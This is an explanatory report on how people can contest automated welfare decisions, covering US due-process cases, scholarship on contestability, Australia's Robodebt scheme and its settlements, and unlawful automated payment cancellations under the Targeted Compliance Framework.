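# Contesting automated welfare decisions: what the benefit scandals teach about AI decision systems

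## Automated benefit decisions and how they are contested

Welfare agencies decide who gets a benefit, and how much, by applying legal rules to facts about a person's income, household or health. Since about 2010, agencies in several countries have used software for much of this work, and it has cut benefits, issued debts and flagged people for fraud, often wrongly and on a large scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, issued debts calculated by spreading people's annual income evenly over fortnights.

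An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or effectively determines, with little or no human judgment. In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations to the US government, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) describe a loan officer who may approve only applicants with a credit score above 580. When an applicant scores 580 or lower, the officer signs the refusal but has no power to decide otherwise.

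Most of the systems behind the benefit scandals used rules and arithmetic that people had written, not machine learning, in which software derives its own rule from past cases. Landau and colleagues expect many government systems to stay that simple for a decade or more, and wrote their recommendations to cover any technique.

### From claim to appeal

A hypothetical claimant earns $1,000 a month cleaning offices and applies for a benefit that tops up low wages. At this stage she bears the burden of proof, which means she must supply the evidence, and her claim fails if her payslips are missing. The agency checks that she qualifies, calculates that she should get $600 a month and starts to pay. Software can do both the check and the calculation.

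Some months later the agency reviews her case. A caseworker may have picked it, or a computer may have, because her file scored high for risk or because her employer's wage reports disagree with hers. Her employer trades under two names and the wage file lists her job twice, so the agency's computer counts her earnings as $2,000 a month. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar earned, so it drops to $100. The computer then applies the $2,000 figure to the previous six months and bills her for a $3,000 overpayment.

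A notice tells a person what was decided about their benefits, why, and how to challenge it. Software can also produce this notice and deduct any debt from later payments. If the person appeals, a human may look at the case for the first time.

Her legal position has also changed, because the agency is now claiming money from her. She had to show that she qualified when she applied, but one would expect the agency to prove the debt. A bill that stands unless she finds six months of old payslips puts the burden of proof back on her.

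### Four kinds of system

Coded eligibility rules are legal conditions that programmers have rewritten as tests a computer can run. If a programmer mistranslates a condition, the program repeats the error for everyone in the same position. Legal aid lawyers in Texas blamed the state's eligibility software for thousands of wrongful denials, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, though this is an opinion column and weak evidence for the numbers. Landau and colleagues warn of a less visible fault. When the legal standard is "medical necessity", a program can check only the factors its designers listed. Unless claimants are allowed to submit other evidence, that list replaces the legal standard.

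Data matching compares records from two sources to find discrepancies. A discrepancy can arise even when the claimant has done nothing wrong, because the records may cover different periods, belong to different people or count one job twice.

Other systems use a formula to turn an assessor's answers about a person's needs into an amount of help, such as weekly hours of home care. Someone who is told only that she gets 20 hours will find the decision hard to contest, because she cannot know whether the assessor ticked a wrong box or the formula gives her condition little weight.

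Agencies use risk scores, which rank people by predicted error or fraud, to choose whom to investigate. Because a score is not formally a decision, the people scored may never learn of it. The Dutch government did not disclose the risk models, indicators, inputs or outputs of its SyRI system even to the court that ruled the system unlawful in 2020 (JUSTICE, *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, 2021).

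| System | Output | What a claimant needs to see to dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded eligibility rules | Eligible or not eligible | The rule as programmed, next to the legal text, and the facts the program tested |
| Data matching | A discrepancy | Both records, the period each covers, and how the agency linked them to her |
| Formula for an amount | Hours or money | The answers as entered, the weight of each, and the calculation |
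| Risk score | A rank or a flag | That the score exists, the data behind it, and what the agency did because of it |

A claimant who sees all this still has to turn it into an argument. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a machine-learned decision by its own standards. First, a recorded fact may be wrong, and the correct one would change the outcome. Second, a fact that the model ignored may override the prediction. Third, several equally well-supported models may disagree about the person. The first two kinds also apply to systems without machine learning, and the cleaner has evidence of the first kind. The third requires someone who can train rival models, so a claimant acting alone could not produce it.

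### Routes of challenge

People contesting a benefit decision usually start with internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its own decision. Next is merits review, in which a tribunal or hearing officer decides afresh whether the decision was correct. Judicial review is narrower because a court checks only whether a decision or policy was lawful. The American disability insurance program had all three in the 1970s, as Justice Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) describes. A worker could ask the state agency to reconsider, then go before an administrative law judge, then request discretionary review by an appeals council, and finally sue in federal court. The statute required the court to accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

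For the cleaner, merits review is the natural route. She brings her payslips, the tribunal sees that she had one job, not two, and she gets her $600 back. But the wage file still lists other people's jobs twice. Powell thought it "unrealistic" to expect the head of an agency to rethink its procedures because a single recipient objected. A successful judicial review can end an unlawful method for everybody, but it takes lawyers and money. A class action covers many people with the same complaint, including some who would never have sued, and spreads the cost among them. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and calls for group rights to contest AI systems.

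An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies. The service is free, and an ombudsman can examine a whole scheme, but can usually only recommend a remedy, which takes effect only if the agency agrees.

### Due process: Goldberg and Mathews

In the United States, due process is the constitutional duty to give fair notice and a hearing before taking a protected benefit or property. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) applied it to welfare. The 20 named plaintiffs were New York City residents who had lost their payments or were about to. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor approved the cut, and a letter gave the recipient seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. If that official agreed with the cut, payment stopped at once. A full hearing was available only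 afterwards, and the state missed its own deadlines for these hearings.

The Court found no fault with the letter, but it rejected the procedure because recipients could never speak to the person who decided. The majority held that the hearing had to come before payments stopped, because stopping them may deprive an eligible person "of the very means by which to live while he waits". The recipient must have timely notice with reasons, a chance to give evidence orally and cross-examine witnesses, and a lawyer if he can find one. The decision maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. A state could also satisfy the Court by continuing to pay benefits at the old level until an appeal is decided.

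Justice Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to keep paying people money that it did not owe them and that they could never repay. The majority accepted that this would happen but thought the cost was justified.

Suing itself helped most of the plaintiffs, who got a hearing or their payments back while the case was pending. The city had cut off Juan DeJesus for refusing drug counselling, although he maintained that he did not use drugs. It restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint. Nothing in the record suggested that anyone had determined whether he used drugs.

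Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court drew back. A state agency had written to Eldridge, who received disability benefits, with a tentative finding that he had recovered. It considered his written reply and ended his payments without a hearing. Powell set out three factors for deciding how much process the Constitution requires:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
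2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would cost.

Eldridge lost on these factors. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so Powell presumed that a cut would usually hurt less than in *Goldberg*. The decision depended on medical reports, which can be assessed well in writing, and the recipient's representative could see the whole file. More hearings would cost money that might come out of other claimants' benefits. Powell acknowledged that a worker could wait more than a year between the cut and a decision after a hearing, but wrote that procedure must fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice Brennan's dissent noted that after the cut, Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure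 and its furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

The cleaner's case comes out differently. She loses $500 of her $1,600 monthly income, and her benefit does depend on need, which places her closer to *Goldberg*. The risk of error is high for anyone whose employer uses two names, but the agency could probably catch the error cheaply by showing her the two wage entries and waiting for an answer before cutting her benefit. An oral hearing would add less, since payslips settle the point. The safeguard would cost the government a letter, some staff time, and $500 for each month of waiting if the agency turns out to be right. A court could well require the letter and the pause, but not a full hearing.

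That balance considers one person at a time, but software errors affect many people at once. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that the *Mathews* test is therefore badly suited to automated systems, because working out a program's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit grows with every decision corrected as a result. Suppose an audit of the matching software costs $200,000. That is hard to justify for the cleaner's $500 a month alone. But if the same fault costs 2,000 people $500 a month each, they lose $1 million a month in total, which easily justifies the audit. Citron also notes that hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. *Goldberg*'s right to cross-examine witnesses does not help much here, since nobody can question a program at a hearing.

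### Contestability and its five steps

Scholars disagree about what contestability should cover. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found no consensus beyond the idea that contestability protects individuals. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Landau and colleagues define it as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, treat it as an individual right, modelled on due process, that should supplement system-wide regulation. EU data protection law already contains a version of this right. Kaminski and Urban place possible designs on two scales, one from precise rules to open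 standards and the other from procedural to substantive rights.

Information alone is too narrow for benefit cases, because a claimant can hold proof of an error and have nowhere to take it. Contestability here means the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. It breaks down into five steps:

1. Know: the person learns that an agency has made a decision about her and that software made or shaped it.
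2. Understand: the notice sets out the facts, the rule and any calculation in words she can follow, with enough detail to show what evidence would answer them.
3. Challenge: she can lodge an appeal in time and at a cost she can bear. Continued benefits belong here, since a person hunting for food money is in no state to fight an agency.
4. Be heard: an impartial person with the power to depart from the software's output considers her evidence, including facts for which the program had no field.
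5. Be corrected: the agency restores the money, cancels the debt and repairs the record, so that the next run does not repeat the error.

If any step fails, the later ones fail too. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a similar chain of failures: no reasons, reasons without evidence, evidence without a forum, a forum without standards, and standards without a remedy. The chain assumes that the person already knows about the decision, so it leaves out anyone given a secret risk score. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that reconsideration must be prompt and that reviewers need access to the record.

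The third and fourth steps also require different amounts of proof. Huang and Grote distinguish between enough evidence to start a review and enough to overturn the decision. An agency that won't start a review without enough evidence to overturn the decision shuts people out at the third step.

Transparency covers the second step and part of the first. Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She has an explanation, but cannot check the score or test what would have changed it. He collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least partial evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart attributes this gap largely to which cases reach court. His coding probably widens it, because in borderline cases he counted challengers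 as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims, which people with strong cases can do more often.

A system can be accurate across many decisions and still be wrong about the one a claimant disputes. Applied to fraud scoring, the ideal system described by Freiesleben and colleagues flags a person when the true probability of fraud, given the facts it uses about her, exceeds a chosen threshold. An actual system can go wrong by using false facts or by estimating the probability badly. But even a system that makes neither error, with a threshold of 80%, flags everyone whose true probability of fraud is 81%, and 19 in 100 of those people are honest. A better model using the same facts would still flag those 19, so they need a way to submit facts it does not have.

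Appeal statistics are also an unreliable guide to accuracy. In *Mathews*, the parties cited reversal rates for disability decisions that ranged from 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3% overall. Neither figure measures how often the original decisions were wrong, because claimants could add new medical evidence on appeal, and a wrong decision that nobody appealed is not counted as a reversal.

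## Robodebt in Australia

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a data-matching program, later nicknamed Robodebt, to claim back what it thought were welfare overpayments. The program treated a person's yearly earnings as if they had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government claimed an average of roughly A$4,100 per person and recovered an average of just under A$2,000 from each person who paid.

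The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits office Centrelink, designed and operated the scheme. The Department of Social Services was in charge of benefit policy. The two departments disagreed about averaging before the scheme began.

### How the program produced a debt

Human Services had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes the older practice. A compliance officer reviewed by hand the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and often asked the claimant and the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped this review, and most cases ran from start to finish without a human. The procedure, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) also sets out, went as follows:

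1. The program took a person's earnings for the year from the tax office, which had them from employers.
2. It divided the total by the 26 fortnights in the year. This is income averaging.
3. It compared the averaged figure with the income that the person had reported to Centrelink for each fortnight.
4. If the averaged figure was higher, Centrelink asked the person to explain the difference.
5. If she did not reply, or the department did not accept her explanation, the program recalculated her benefit from the averaged income and issued a debt for the difference. The department assumed that she was at fault and added a "recovery fee" of 10%.
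6. The department deducted the money from her later benefits, or took it from her tax refund or bank account. It sent debt collectors after some people who did not respond.

### A worked example

Suppose a kitchen hand earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December 2014, or A$26,000 in all. The job then ends, and he receives Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment payment, from January to June 2015. Every fortnight during that period, he truthfully reports zero income.

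In 2014–15 a single person on Newstart could earn A$100 a fortnight before the payment fell. It then fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$100 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above A$250. The full basic rate for a single person without children was about A$515 a fortnight.

The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and concludes that he earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The reduction for that income is

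0.50 × (250 − 100) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 250) = 75 + 450 = A$525.

This is more than the whole payment, so the program concludes that he was entitled to nothing and must return all 13 payments.

| | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July–December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January–June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Newstart due per fortnight, January–June | A$515 | A$0 |
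| Debt for 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$6,695 |
| 10% fee | A$0 | A$669.50 |

Both columns total A$26,000 in earnings, so the tax record and his reports are both accurate. The program went wrong by assigning half of his wages to months when he had no job. The exact thresholds matter little, because any benefit that shrinks as fortnightly income rises can produce a false debt in the same way.

The example assumes that the tax record covers the whole year. Kyrou describes averaging over the period the employer's information covered, so a record with the right start and end dates would have protected the kitchen hand. Correct dates would not have helped a waiter who worked for one café all year but had 30 hours of shifts one fortnight and none the next.

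Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the later public inquiry and found that almost nobody who had earnings had completely stable ones (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). In Austaxpolicy, he adds that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The government used an unlawful method against 433,000 people, but some of them did owe money because they had under-reported their income. When the department recalculated the debts from actual earnings, a few people still owed as much as they had paid or more. The government could not tell from the program how many of the debts were also wrong in amount, because the program did not use what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

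### Why the debts were unlawful

Under the Social Security Act, the benefit due for a fortnight depended on the person's income in that fortnight. A debt existed only if they had received more than that amount. The department therefore needed evidence of what they earned in each fortnight for which it claimed a debt. A yearly total divided by 26 is good evidence of that only for someone who earned at a steady rate.

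Murphy's judgment includes a declaration, a court order stating the legal position. Under it, a debt was invalid if the department relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person had probably earned at a constant rate. The declaration would not cover the debt of an office worker whose contract showed the same salary all year. Kyrou is stricter, considering averaging lawful only as a last resort in very rare circumstances, and sees no justification for the 10% fee at all.

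The scheme also moved the burden of proof to claimants, since it treated their silence as proof that they owed the money. It went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job she had left five years earlier, with an employer that had since closed. Human Services could find such evidence more easily than claimants could, because it had legal powers to get wage information from employers. But under the scheme it no longer had to look for the evidence, and its officers stopped using those powers.

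### The warnings before the launch

The government knew of the legal problem before the scheme started. When Human Services first proposed it in late 2014, Social Services asked its in-house lawyers, who advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. A policy adviser warned at the same time that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes this history from the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

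In February 2015 Human Services sent a briefing to Scott Morrison, the minister for Social Services and later prime minister. The briefing included Social Services' advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on February 20, agreeing that the two departments should develop the idea and consider what legislation it required.

By March 3, the cabinet proposal no longer contained the warning. It did not mention averaging or legal risk, and it stated that no legislation was necessary. It also falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The government expected the package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

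Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison knew that the scheme still involved averaging and had read a few weeks earlier that it needed new legislation, but he did not ask why that advice had apparently been reversed. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on the same events and found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the departments were drafting the proposal. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct and, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The Royal Commission was harsher on him, but it applied a different test, since a minister can fail in his duty to ask an obvious question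 without being corrupt.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and some critics suggested that averaging was unlawful. Alan Tudge, then the minister for Human Services, responded in part by using information about individual benefit recipients in the media. Holmes called this an abuse of his power and found that it discouraged criticism.

In January 2017 Human Services paused the program to fix practical problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman could examine the whole method rather than one debt, but he depended on the departments for documents. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, met his staff on January 16. According to the Royal Commission, she did not tell them about the 2014 legal advice.

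The Ombudsman eventually received the 2014 advice, along with a new opinion from 2017 that contradicted it. The Royal Commission found that the 2017 opinion was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. An accompanying explanation falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since revised its plans for averaging. The instructions given to the lawyers in 2014 described the scheme that the government later built, so they would have shown that both claims were false. The Royal Commission found that officials had deliberately withheld those instructions.

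In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It investigated six people and cleared all but Wilson and Withnell. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

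### The tribunal decisions that nobody saw

People who appealed against their debts often won. They could apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for merits review at a lower level, and either side could then seek review at a higher one. Between 2016 and 2022, the lower level made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as evidence of a debt and around 114 that accepted it in the circumstances, so 79% went against averaging. This is not an error rate for all Robodebts, since it covers only people who appealed, but it strongly suggested that something was wrong with the method. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports Holmes's finding that the decisions accepting averaging did not consider the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make it unlawful, which weakens them as support for the method.

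Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, wrote the most thorough of the adverse decisions. Before deciding a case in March 2017, he put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions but did not attend. The submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law, and he ruled the same way four more times that year.

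A court ruling on the same point would have bound the department in later cases. A tribunal decision is not binding in that way, because merits review replaces the agency's decision about one person and leaves other tribunal members free to reach a different view. An earlier decision can at most persuade them, and only if somebody can read it. The tribunal held its lower-level hearings in private, with only the claimant present, and did not publish the decisions. A claimant in Perth therefore could not cite a case that someone else had won in Brisbane the month before, and the member hearing her appeal might not know about it either.

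The department received all the tribunal decisions and was the only party that could count them. Its lawyers reviewed the adverse ones and found no legal error to appeal. It still kept averaging income, reasoning that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. It did not tell claimants or the tribunal about the earlier rulings. Australian government bodies have a duty to act as model litigants, and Kyrou says this duty required the department to disclose them.

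An appeal to the higher level would usually have produced a published decision, and the case could then have gone to court. Claimants who had won had no reason to appeal, so only the department could take these cases further. In May 2018 an official advised against challenging one decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". By not appealing, the department gave up a single debt and continued to use averaging for everyone else.

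Knowledge of the rulings did not spread far inside the department either. The department's head never learned of them, although the law required her to consider relevant tribunal decisions. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That ruling contained the main argument in favour of people who asked for an internal review.

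The government did not renew Carney's term on the tribunal in September 2017. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Leaving the tribunal freed him to speak publicly, and in 2018 he published an article calling the scheme a legal and moral injustice. The article and another tribunal decision prompted Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft of August 2018 concluded that the law did not permit the averaging. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave the same answer 13 months later, in September 2019.

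Kyrou, who led the tribunal when he gave his account in 2024, described how a replacement body would handle such a case. It must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, and it can compel an agency to attend. Its president can refer an important case to a senior panel, whose ruling other members must take into account in similar cases. The president must also report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou was confident that these powers together would have stopped Robodebt, probably in March 2017, but he acknowledged that an agency could still avoid a panel ruling by settling. This is a real weakness because the department protected Robodebt by letting individual claimants win.

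### What the courts decided and what the government conceded

The scheme ended after a legal challenge by Deanna Amato, who sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid over a debt for which the government had taken her tax refund. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded before trial that the debt was invalid, and on November 27 the Federal Court declared it invalid in terms both sides had agreed. The order settled only Amato's debt. It was made because averaged income alone could not show that she owed anything, and the same reason applied to hundreds of thousands of others. That month, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

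Also in November 2019, Katherine Prygodicz and five others began a class action. They claimed that the government had been negligent and had been unjustly enriched by money it had no right to collect. During the case the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. In 2020 it decided to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. The two sides then settled the remaining claims for about A$112 million, and Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. Shared equally among the 381,000 people who had paid, that would come to less than A$300 each.

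The legal results of 2021 differ in legal weight. The declaration that debts based solely on averaging were invalid is a court order, although the government had agreed to it. The government settled the claims of negligence and unjust enrichment without a trial or an admission of liability. Murphy's description of "a massive failure of public administration" is a judge's opinion of the evidence, given while approving a settlement.

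Murphy also thought there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, rather than that they should have known. He wrote that, given a choice between a mistake and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the mistake. He had not seen the documents that would make this conclusion much harder to support.

### The Royal Commission's recommendations

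A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, and Holmes reported in July 2023. Her inquiry made public thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in the class action. A royal commission can compel evidence and make findings, but it cannot award compensation or convict anyone.

The Royal Commission's recommendations on automation were fairly modest. It said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, and the agency's website should disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works. Independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also proposed a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness and ease of use.

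An expert with access to the business rules could have found the fault in Robodebt in an afternoon, since it lay in a single calculation that divided income evenly across fortnights. Many claimants might have needed only a plain-language explanation to spot it. A student with a summer job, for example, could have challenged the statement "We have assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight."

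The Royal Commission also made recommendations about the parts of the process that the software did not run. It said the agency should not recover a debt while a person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. It wanted to restore a six-year limit on recovery, which Parliament had removed in 2016, arguing that benefit recipients should be treated like any other debtors. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations. The Australian Government accepted, fully or in principle, the 56 recommendations that it counted, and later consulted on laws for automated decisions in general.

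### Misfeasance and the 2026 settlement

The newly released documents reopened the class action. In September 2024 two of its members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that no judge who had seen the new evidence would have approved the settlement, and that the group should be able to sue for misfeasance in public office.

This is a civil wrong involving the abuse of public power. As Beach explains, the claimant must show that a public officer did something invalid while purporting to carry out official duties, and that this caused harm. The difficult part is proving the officer's state of mind. The officer must have known the act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and must also have intended the harm, known it was likely, or consciously disregarded the risk. Even severe incompetence is not enough.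 The claim named the holders of five senior posts, four in Human Services and one in Social Services.

The parties reached an agreement after mediation in July 2025. On June 23, 2026, Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders by consent, allowed the claimants to add misfeasance to their case, and approved a new settlement. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million: up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and A$60 million to run the payment scheme.

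Beach had to decide whether the settlement was a fair and reasonable compromise, which depended partly on the strength of the misfeasance claim. He called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" but did not find that anyone had committed misfeasance. He thought the government could easily have been held liable for its officials' conduct, but that it would have been harder to prove what each official had known. In his view, the case was strongest for the period from 2017, when the problems were already apparent and the scheme continued for more than two years.

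People from whom the government collected money under an averaged debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without submitting evidence. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which requires proof but may bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

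People get nothing if they answered the first letter with their income details and the department then based their debts on those details. They had the same worry as everyone else, but never received an unlawful debt.

One objector said the settlement again required people to produce evidence from a time when many were in severe hardship and could not afford to see a doctor, let alone keep records. The objection is valid, but weaker than it would have been against the original scheme, because people have nothing to prove if the government's own records show that they paid. Beach considered the requirement proportionate for the others because their loss was not self-evident.

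The requirement to register may exclude more people than the requirement for proof. About 116,000 people had registered by the time of the hearing. Even if all of them had received averaged debts, they would be fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 people who did. Any money left over returns to the government.

The compensation is only beginning to reach people. An estimate before the court had all fixed payments made by February 2027 and all individually assessed claims by the end of July 2028. Beach awarded A$35 million of the compensation to the company that had helped fund the litigation, and *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the funder had appealed. In September Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026), which deals with how the payments count for other purposes. *Compensation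 payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) describes the plan as an exemption from tax and income tests for about 125,000 people. Without the exemption from income tests, compensation for a wrongful benefit debt could have reduced the recipient's current benefit.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and the two settlements, so much of it is probably money the government claimed but never collected.

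## Australia after Robodebt: the Targeted Compliance Framework

While the Royal Commission was investigating Robodebt, Australian agencies were unlawfully cancelling unemployment payments with another automated system. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the software. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, pays the benefits and decides the heavier penalties. Contractors called providers set most people's tasks and report those who miss them.

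Unlike in most Robodebt cases, an official made a finding before the software cancelled the payment of someone who had persistently missed tasks, but no one decided whether to cancel it.

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the path to cancellation:

1. A job seeker starts in the "Green Zone". If she misses a task without a valid reason, she gets a demerit and moves to the "Warning Zone". Her payment may also stop until she gets back in touch.
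2. After her third demerit, her provider interviews her to check whether the tasks suit her circumstances. After her fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If either finds that she cannot manage the tasks, she returns to the Green Zone.
3. If Services Australia finds that she can manage them, she enters the "Penalty Zone". Three months without a failure would take her back to Green.
4. Each time she fails in the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia official decides whether she had a reasonable excuse. Without one, the first failure costs her a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, she loses her payment altogether, gets nothing for four weeks and has to claim again.

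Few people on these payments have enough savings to cover four weeks. The Ombudsman cites research that puts the poverty line for a single adult at A$978 a fortnight, above the usual rates of JobSeeker Payment, the successor to Newstart.

### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, the department was required to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on April 8 replaced "must" with "may" in the law, giving officials the legal discretion to weigh a person's circumstances before choosing an outcome. In its explanatory memorandum, the government said that a penalty might have no practical effect or might be the wrong response, and gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

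Suppose a woman with two previous penalties sleeps through a 9 am appointment and turns up at 2 pm. Oversleeping is probably not a reasonable excuse, so her case depends on the second question in this table.

| Question | Law before April 2022 | Law from April 2022 | Practice from April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she have a reasonable excuse? | An official decides | An official decides | An official decided |
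| If not, should she lose her payment? | Yes, always | An official decides | The software cancelled it |

The agencies left the software as it was. As soon as the official recorded that she had no reasonable excuse, the program cancelled her payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the officials did not consider the second question themselves either, so the software was not just carrying out a choice they had already made.

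The law lets DEWR's secretary, the head of the department, use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as the secretary's own. According to the Ombudsman's guidance, courts have not settled whether a human must exercise every discretion personally. But even if a program may exercise a discretion, this one did not, because it had no step for weighing circumstances and produced the same result for everyone who reached that point.

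The agencies made 985 such decisions about 964 people before DEWR stopped them on July 4, 2024. All were unlawful for the same reason, but a lawful process might have led to the same outcome in some cases. An official might have spared the woman who came at two and cancelled the payment of a man who had ignored every message for months. Because nobody made those judgments, it is impossible to tell from the records how many people would have kept their payments.

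The harm fell disproportionately on First Nations people, who were 46% of those affected but an average of 16% of the people using provider-led services, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, which an official exercising the discretion could have considered.

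### How the agencies missed the change

DEWR had asked for the new wording. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it saw no need to change any process. Its policy team knew the software cancelled payments automatically and thought the lawyers knew too, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

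Services Australia came close to finding the problem before the bill reached Parliament. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". The agencies met on April 27, and DEWR then wrote that the bill was not intended to change any process and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again, and no record of how it had reached that view.

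Later routine checks could not have caught the error. DEWR tested its software against its business rules, the department's written instructions for the system. Those instructions still called for automatic cancellation, so the software passed. Services Australia checked whether decisions were supported by legislation, but it assumed that the automated step was lawful. To find the error, someone would have had to compare the program with the amended Act, where the difference was a single word.

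The people affected could not easily have found the defect either. The second Ombudsman report concluded that Services Australia's penalty letters did not explain its decisions well enough. A person who appealed would naturally argue about her excuse, since that was what the official had considered. She could have found the defect only if she knew that the law required another decision and that nobody had made it.

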